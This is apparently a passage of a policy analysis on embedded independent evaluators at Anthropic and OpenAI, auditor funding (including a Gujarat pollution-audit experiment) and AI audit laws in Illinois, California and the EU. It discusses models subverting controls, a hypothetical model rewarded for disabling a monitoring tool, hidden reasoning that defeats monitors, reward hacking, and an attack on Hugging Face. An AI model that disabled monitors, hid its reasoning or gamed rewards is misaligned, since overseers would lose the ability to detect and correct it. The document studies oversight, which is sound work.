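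METR had less freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, because the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose. To remove a passage under the new agreement, Anthropic has to show that it belongs in an agreed category. This makes it harder to remove one merely because it is embarrassing, although METR and Anthropic could still disagree about what a category covers.

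The ban on seeing model architecture could make it harder for METR to judge how far it can trust models' written reasoning, since it used architectural details to do this in the spring. If a future design allowed more hidden reasoning, monitors that read the written version would become less useful. According to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the same evaluators may work for other developers. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR may therefore have to argue that a detail is important before it can see it.

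Anthropic plans to offer other evaluators two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, is working under these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to cuts they can dispute in public.

SecureBio's work needs careful handling because a detailed account of how a model could help with a biological weapon might itself be dangerous. But an approval requirement also lets Anthropic block harmless criticism. A list of information that SecureBio must not publish would protect the dangerous details without giving Anthropic that power. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

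On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access, METR published a report on how much the company was using AI to speed up its development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and prompted calls for regulation. NPR doesn't say whether the embedded team did the work, but METR was willing to publish something uncomfortable about Anthropic.

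### The four assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same day, also sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication while the company responds to a problem.

Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their alignment or the controls on them.
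- Strong tests do not cause the models to attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

It will publish one report on training and a second on the other three claims. Six people working full-time for four months would put in about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

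That is enough time to do more than check OpenAI's documents. Apollo can put its own questions to checkpoints from mid-training, look at the rewards and reasoning from the runs that produced them, and examine cases that OpenAI's monitors flagged. The claim about internal use will still be hard to support, because to say that no attempt occurred, Apollo has to know that the records are complete and the monitors reliable.

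Transluce has the narrower job of assessing whether OpenAI's own tests are good enough to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked). Its staff can review the tests and a large number of past transcripts, and run some tests of their own, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

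The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but readers will learn only about models that OpenAI has released. If the agreement had been in force during the summer, Transluce could have studied the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack but could not have published what it found.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Transluce can therefore raise a serious problem with people above the managers it deals with, but the public would have to trust the committee to respond.

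METR's assessment covers the part of training where Apollo's argument applies most directly. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR proposed in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment is less expansive than the proposal.

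Goodfire will use its software to monitor training, track down unwanted behaviour and help improve the models' alignment. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair given that OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal is a point in favour of Goodfire's independence. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less likely than the other assessments to tell the public whether OpenAI's claims are true.

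### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo has an unusual rule about information it learns from OpenAI's employees. If an engineer told Apollo that a model in training got higher rewards when it disabled a monitoring tool, that would be important evidence against the claim that training did not encourage subversion.

Apollo can discuss it with engineers on OpenAI's approved list. If an engineer who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

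After an approved conversation, Apollo still can't publish what the engineer told it. It can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, in which the company vouches for the information. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can use the information in its report.

If OpenAI declines, Apollo can try to establish the fact itself. In this example, it could search the training records for episodes in which the model disabled the tool and check the rewards. If it found such episodes, it could publish the result as its own finding. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, so readers might see the conclusion without the supporting records. But OpenAI has agreed not to request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable.

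But Apollo may not be able to get the records. The training run might fall outside the models and periods in the agreement, or OpenAI might withhold the data because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo would then have to leave out what the engineer had told it. It could tell readers that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers might learn that Apollo couldn't fully check whether training encouraged subversion, but not about the monitoring tool.

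The rule has a reasonable purpose, since engineers can misremember or have incomplete information, and a careful evaluator wouldn't present an unconfirmed remark as a finding. The right to report a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI, because a report with many refusals would look bad. But readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had refused because the engineer was mistaken, because the information was secret, or because the remark was true and embarrassing.

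The engineer also takes a risk, because to get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants the company to confirm. If only a few people on the approved list knew about the monitoring tool, OpenAI could probably work out who had mentioned it. Employees who understand this may keep quiet about the things Apollo most needs to hear. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce the problem.

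### How close this comes to employee-like access

Many researchers objected that OpenAI's agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

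Transluce agrees with the critics on the facts. It says its access goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had, but isn't comparable to an employee's.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assessments, replied that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to current safety claims. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it had a process for confirming what they had learned informally.

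The access Ahmad describes is valuable. Apollo doesn't need every Slack message to find out whether a particular reward encouraged subversion, and the training records may be much better evidence. But Von Arx is right that an evaluator first has to know which reward to examine. Messages and informal conversations can reveal staff worries that nobody has put into the formal documents.

Anthropic's agreement with METR also weakens the argument about missing standards. Anthropic had no more of a standard to follow than OpenAI did and also has trade secrets to protect, yet it gave METR access close to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic listed what the evaluators may not see, whereas OpenAI listed what they may see. METR can therefore usually investigate unexpected findings at Anthropic straight away, while Apollo or Transluce may have to ask OpenAI for permission.

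OpenAI may have had another reason for caution. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI might worry that an assessor's report would be used as evidence against it, which could make it slower to widen access. There is no sign that the lawsuit shaped the agreements.

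Mother Jones objects that OpenAI also approves the assessors' staff in many cases. Some screening is hard to avoid when outsiders will handle unreleased models. OpenAI can check Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce. But a company could use such a check to keep out a well-qualified critic. A company could make this harder, without exposing anyone's private details, by publishing how many people it rejected and the general reasons.

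### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that no leading AI developer should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator's pay and other rewards should not depend on its findings.

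The condition about other business is awkward for Accenture because it helps companies and governments adopt AI, and Anthropic sells AI to both. To the extent that Accenture earns money by installing Claude for its clients, it could lose sales, as well as its relationship with Anthropic, if a report frightened those clients. This problem would remain even if Anthropic paid a fixed fee for the evaluations and never commented on the results.

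ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice, which Anthropic sees as an advantage. That experience should help Faculty test whether safeguards work in an ordinary office. It is less obviously useful for finding out whether a model is deceiving the people who train it, and it does not remove the conflict of interest.

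The letter would allow Anthropic to pay for an evaluation, provided that the payment didn't depend on the result. Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. That would make evaluators less financially dependent on the company. In October, Anthropic listed freedom from such dependence among its requirements for embedded evaluators. Accenture is probably large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but Faculty might find it harder to walk away from a project on this scale.

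David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about fees but not the one about personal ties, which are hard to avoid in such a small field.

### The risk of becoming too close

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work there to notice dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic admits the comparison isn't perfect. One important difference is that a bank can't ask its regulator to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

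Evaluators who spend months in a company's office may come to share its staff's assumptions, become reluctant to embarrass colleagues they like, or hope to be hired. METR has admitted that concern for its relationships with companies affected some of its judgements in the Hugging Face report, even though its investigators had spent only six days at OpenAI. Longer stays could make the problem worse.

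But outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access, so keeping evaluators out of the companies wouldn't solve the problem. Familiarity has advantages too. Employees may speak more frankly to someone they know, and an evaluator who understands how a company normally works is more likely to notice when something is wrong.

OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which may make it harder for an assessor to move straight into a job at the company. METR keeps its Anthropic team separate from its other staff, even from researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also keeps most of METR's experts from checking whether the embedded team has become too sympathetic to the company. Rotating the team might help because new members would ask questions that the others had stopped asking, although they would need time to learn Anthropic's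 systems.

### Testing an agreement against AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets out the minimum conditions under which third-party evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare their agreements without piecing together the terms from announcements and news reports.

Transluce's agreement gives it more time than the 20 days that AEF-1 suggests. Six weeks contain 30 business days, or about 28 after the Christmas and New Year holidays, and Transluce would still have more than 20 if OpenAI closed for a further week.

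However, the assignment is much larger than a test of one model. Transluce has to judge a collection of OpenAI's tests, read a large number of transcripts and examine OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. A few more days changed how the investigators of the Hugging Face attack understood a central agent. Transluce could easily meet the minimum and still run out of time, particularly if OpenAI takes a week to answer a request for more records.

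An evaluator can also meet a standard for working conditions and still be unable to tell the public what it found. For Transluce, the rule about internal-only models will probably matter more than an extra week. When Transluce reports its conditions, it should therefore state which conclusions rest only on released models and whether the ban excluded anything that would have changed them. The agreement allows Transluce to disclose when OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

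Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether a model is ready for release. To do this, Transluce would need to see the scores, the advice that OpenAI's leaders received, and what they did with that advice.

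## Who pays the auditor: a randomised experiment in Gujarat

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, while METR works inside the company and covers its own costs. Comparing their reports won't show how much payment matters, because the two organisations differ in many other ways. Four economists studied the question with a more controlled comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the economists changed that arrangement for a random half of the factories and followed both halves for two years.

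### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported the readings to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. The regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and did so fairly often.

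Each plant hired its own auditor and negotiated the price. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a full audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

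### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
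- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the college readings (a measure of how widely they vary) to put all the pollutants on the same scale. They then averaged the results for water and air pollutants separately, and took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose water readings were 0.4 standard deviations too low and whose air readings were 0.2 too low would score −0.3.

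The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees. Auditors gained nothing by exaggerating pollution, because their bonus depended on how closely their reports matched the backcheck, not on finding violations.

### More honest reports and somewhat less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without having warned the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did.

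| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more plants just under the particulate limit than the colleges did.

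Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The new system therefore didn't improve reporting simply by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This pattern fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

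The evidence on pollution is weaker than that on honesty, because part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

### What the experiment cannot separate

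Plants under the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, or whether changing who paid would have worked on its own. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would. If plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have looked for lenient ones, and without backchecks an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe.

Some weaker evidence is available about the separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under the system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but no group of plants had every change except the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump. The paper also cites a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have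 more business at stake. That study is closer to a test of payment alone, though it wasn't a randomised experiment.

The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment tested what happens when clients no longer pay their auditors, but not whether a compulsory charge on the plants would work. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

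Gujarat adopted part of the new system permanently. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator has required random assignment of auditors since 2015. India's 2025 national rules bar auditors from having relationships with the industries they audit but don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

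### Checking an evaluator of AI

J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, suggests in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* that the reforms, if suitably adapted, would produce similar results in other audit markets. In their own paper, the economists more cautiously say that their findings may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluation differs from pollution measurement in ways that make this caution sensible.

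The backchecks worked because someone could measure the same pollutant at the same place a few days later. A second team can rerun an AI benchmark in much the same way, but even honest teams may get different results, as the government institutes did in their 2024 exercise.

It is much harder to check a judgement such as Anthropic's 2025 claim that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. Nobody can take a second reading of that risk, and a year without a disaster would be poor evidence that the estimate was right. A second evaluator could review the reasoning, as METR did, but its conclusion would also be a judgement.

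One partial solution is to give evaluators some problems with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a government institute could train a model to deceive its users in certain situations and send it to an evaluator without explanation. The evaluator's report would show whether it was competent and had done the work. But artificial faults may be easier to find than real ones, and an evaluator could report all of them and still be too generous about a client's product.

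Random assignment would also need changes. In its first year, the experiment could draw on 42 audit firms that all took the same kinds of measurement. AI evaluators have different specialities, and an expert in virology may not be able to detect deception. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need this time, which would suit evaluators working inside AI companies.

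### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A company that pays for an evaluation can gain an advantage without anyone falsifying a result. In 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. That December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that the public learned of the funding only on the day OpenAI presented o3. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier.

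Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role either. They had agreed to keep the problems confidential, and most thought that only Epoch would use them, according to a complaint described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on them.

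Besiroglu said Epoch could still check OpenAI's results with a "holdout" set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, but that set wasn't ready. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, according to The Decoder. FrontierMath therefore had no equivalent of a Gujarat backcheck when OpenAI announced the score.

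People who took FrontierMath for an independent test had no way of knowing, until the day of the announcement, that OpenAI, which held the record score, had paid for it. They learned even later that OpenAI had many of the answers. That access was probably a more serious problem than the funding, because OpenAI could have used the answers to raise its score. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the score was wrong.

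In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public as well. It also said OpenAI had commissioned additional, harder problems. Earlier disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a score, but it doesn't stop a funder from misusing the answers, so a finished holdout set and a written ban on training on the data would also have been useful.

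### Who could pay for AI evaluation

The main ways of funding AI evaluators differ in who would bear the cost and who would choose the evaluator.

| Source of money | Who bears the cost | Who chooses the evaluator | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client fees | The developer under evaluation | Usually the developer | Evaluators compete by being lenient or cheap |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and individual donors | The evaluator and developer agree to work together | Donations dry up, or donors support work on only some risks |
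| Tax | Taxpayers | The government | Ministers cut the budget or interfere |
| Pooled levy | All the developers that the law covers | A third body | The third body becomes too close to industry or works too slowly |

Client fees are the easiest to arrange, but they come closest to the old system in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues compare them to the fees that banks paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. They also describe a compromise in the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. A similar power over AI developers would stop them from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and it wouldn't require a new fund.

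Donations free an evaluator such as METR from relying on client fees, but they may be too small or unpredictable to pay for regular audits of every leading developer. A company could make its own funding more like a donation by putting the money in a trust. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta started the trust with $130 million for six years and can't take the money back. But the board depends on Meta for further funding, so it might hesitate to annoy the company when the money is running low.

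Tax-funded evaluators don't need to please a client or a donor, but they can have small budgets and rapid changes of leadership, as CAISI has. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay because they create the risks, know most about them and profit from the products. That seems fair, although developers could pass some of the cost on to customers.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers are also worth considering as a source of funding. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it should want an accurate evaluation. But it has less reason to investigate harm that its policy excludes or damage far above its payout limit, and AI catastrophes could easily be either. Business customers could also pay for evaluations, but each would be tempted to wait for another to do it.

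### How a pooled levy would work

Kalkar and colleagues recommend a legally required levy on developers. The fee would depend on how much evaluation a company's models needed, including how many kinds of model it had and how much they changed. One precedent is the fees American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their products. These companies can't choose a more lenient regulator.

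A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money and choose the evaluators. Evaluators would submit plans for the work, and a committee would reject any plan with inadequate methods, security or staff. It would compare prices only after that, because a low price in Gujarat was often a sign that the auditor hadn't done the measurements. The developer could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose the replacement itself.

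The administrator would pay in stages as the evaluator collected data, delivered its evidence and submitted its report. The amount wouldn't depend on whether the findings were favourable or how many faults the evaluator found. Part of the fund would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

The proposal has no equivalent of Gujarat's accuracy bonus. To be paid, an evaluator would need to have certified staff and follow its approved plan or justify any changes. These conditions are a reasonable substitute when nobody knows the right answer, but an evaluator could follow every step and still interpret the results too generously. An oversight body would also review samples of evaluators' work, which might catch some such cases.

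Brundage and colleagues point out that even a small levy could pay for a lot of evaluation. A 0.1% levy on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million, as much as CAISI's yearly budget. But if a few very large companies supplied most of the money, they would have a strong reason to lobby for lower fees or a weaker administrator.

Speed would be another difficulty, because a competition between evaluators could easily take longer than the four days SecureBio had with Astra. The administrator would probably have to choose evaluators months in advance and keep them assigned to a developer through several releases. The administrator and most of the other bodies in the plan would also have to be created first.

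Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying evaluators, because there is little evidence about which works best. The Gujarat experiment supports taking the choice of auditor away from the client and repeating some of the auditor's work, but it can't show that a levy is better than another source of money. Governments could therefore start with a simpler arrangement, in which a public body chooses the evaluator, the developer pays a fixed fee, and part of that fee funds a second evaluator to repeat some of the tests.

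## Evaluation and audit under law: Illinois, California and the European Union

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old audit system. California and New York also regulate these developers, but only Illinois requires an audit, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

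California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that have shown the state they can assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 requires some AI auditors to register. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In the European Union, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to use outside evaluators, with exceptions.

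The table compares the main terms. The American entries are based on the texts of the laws, as given in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million | Auditors; no developer has to hire one | Companies that sign and whose models pose "systemic risk" |
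| Who may evaluate | A competent third party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | From 2029, only registered auditors may check compliance with state law; IVO status is optional | Qualified independent evaluators |
| Guaranteed access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None | Adequate access, information and time |
| Who pays | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The client may pay; an IVO's fee can't depend on the result | The signatory appoints the evaluator and would normally pay |
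| What happens on failure | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | The state can withdraw an auditor's designation or registration | Fines if the company has also broken the EU's AI Act |

### What an Illinois auditor has to check

The Illinois law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. It covers models that give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

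A covered developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

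Because developers write their own frameworks, an auditor could find that a company had followed its rules without assessing whether they were strict enough. A developer that promised little might get a better report than a more cautious competitor that missed one demanding commitment. It is also hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise, such as OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk.

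Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This duty is more concrete, and to check it an auditor has to compare what the company told the public with what its staff knew. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report worked in a similar way and led Anthropic to correct a claim about its own training.

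This could also help in a case like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI declared Critical and adequately safeguarded on the same day. An auditor with the test results and committee records from August could find out when staff first believed the model had crossed the threshold, and whether anyone had delayed the formal finding.

The compulsory audit doesn't have to cover the section of the law on reporting critical safety incidents. That section requires developers to report these incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The auditor can still examine how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must describe that. It would have been sensible to include the reporting deadlines too, after a summer in which several developers were slow to notice what their models had done.

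### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

An Illinois auditor can demand more than most outside evaluators get, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. But the auditor's right of access covers "materials", and the law doesn't mention interviewing employees or running tests on a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary to assess the company's controls, but the developer could reply that documents are enough, and a court might have to decide.

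The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them. State officials can also request the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better in this respect, because METR can object publicly to a redaction. The Illinois law doesn't give auditors that right, and it lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on them.

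The ban on financial interests should stop a developer from hiring an auditor in which it owns shares. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether a large business partnership counts. Accenture, for example, would be a questionable auditor for Anthropic because the two companies are partners. Ordinary audit fees are allowed. A developer can also replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, and nobody has to repeat any of an auditor's work.

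Only the Illinois attorney general can sue over a violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter anyone. An unfavourable audit doesn't block a release, but it could still cost the developer money, because the attorney general could use it as evidence and customers and investors could read the published version. Illinois therefore has more power over a developer than anyone has under the voluntary White House Accord.

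Illinois also charges covered developers a small fee to cover the state's cost of administering the law, but the fee does not pay for the audits.

### California designates auditors but requires no audits

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation (IVO) by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but they will help decide who is qualified to examine their employers.

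The state can suspend or remove an IVO for faults such as misrepresenting its work, poor record-keeping or weak cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to tell the state what it found at any particular company.

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or insurers. It might also hope an audit would help it in court, since SB 813 makes audits relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from AI systems.

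An early version of the bill would have given developers a much stronger incentive to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-designated body had certified its model, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise. But the presumption would also have made a certificate from a lenient assessor extremely valuable. Legislators were probably right to drop it while nobody knows how reliable these assessments will be, although without it a developer with something to hide has little reason to take part.

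AB 1405 is stricter about auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably covers a check on whether a developer followed its legally required framework, but not a test of whether a model can write malicious software. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Accountants and accountancy firms can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead.

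Earlier versions of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hoped to work for the developer could therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job the day after finishing.

A more useful provision requires each report to describe what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its access. An auditor that never saw a model's training records, for example, would have to tell the client so in writing. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

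Registration could be expensive for small organisations. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports a state estimate that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Fees would be lower if many auditors of ordinary business software also registered, or if the state paid part of the cost.

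### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting these duties. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models for systemic risks.

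A signatory can go without outside evaluators if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it searched early enough for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

One exception saves scarce experts from testing every minor update from scratch, and the other allows for cases where no qualified evaluator is available. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether two models are similarly safe, which an outsider might usefully check. A company could also offer evaluators too little time or too little freedom to publish, and then report that no qualified organisation had accepted.

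Breaking the Code isn't an offence in itself, but the European Commission can fine a company that breaks its duties under the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than any penalty in the Illinois law.

The Code also calls on signatories to use "state of the art" methods for modelling systemic risk, which means tracing how a model could lead to harm and estimating how likely that is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code doesn't define "state of the art" and that experts don't agree on which methods are best. Nuclear engineers have modelled risk since the 1970s by listing the ways a reactor can fail and calculating the probability of each chain of events. This method is hard to apply to a general-purpose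 AI model because nobody can list all the ways the model might fail.

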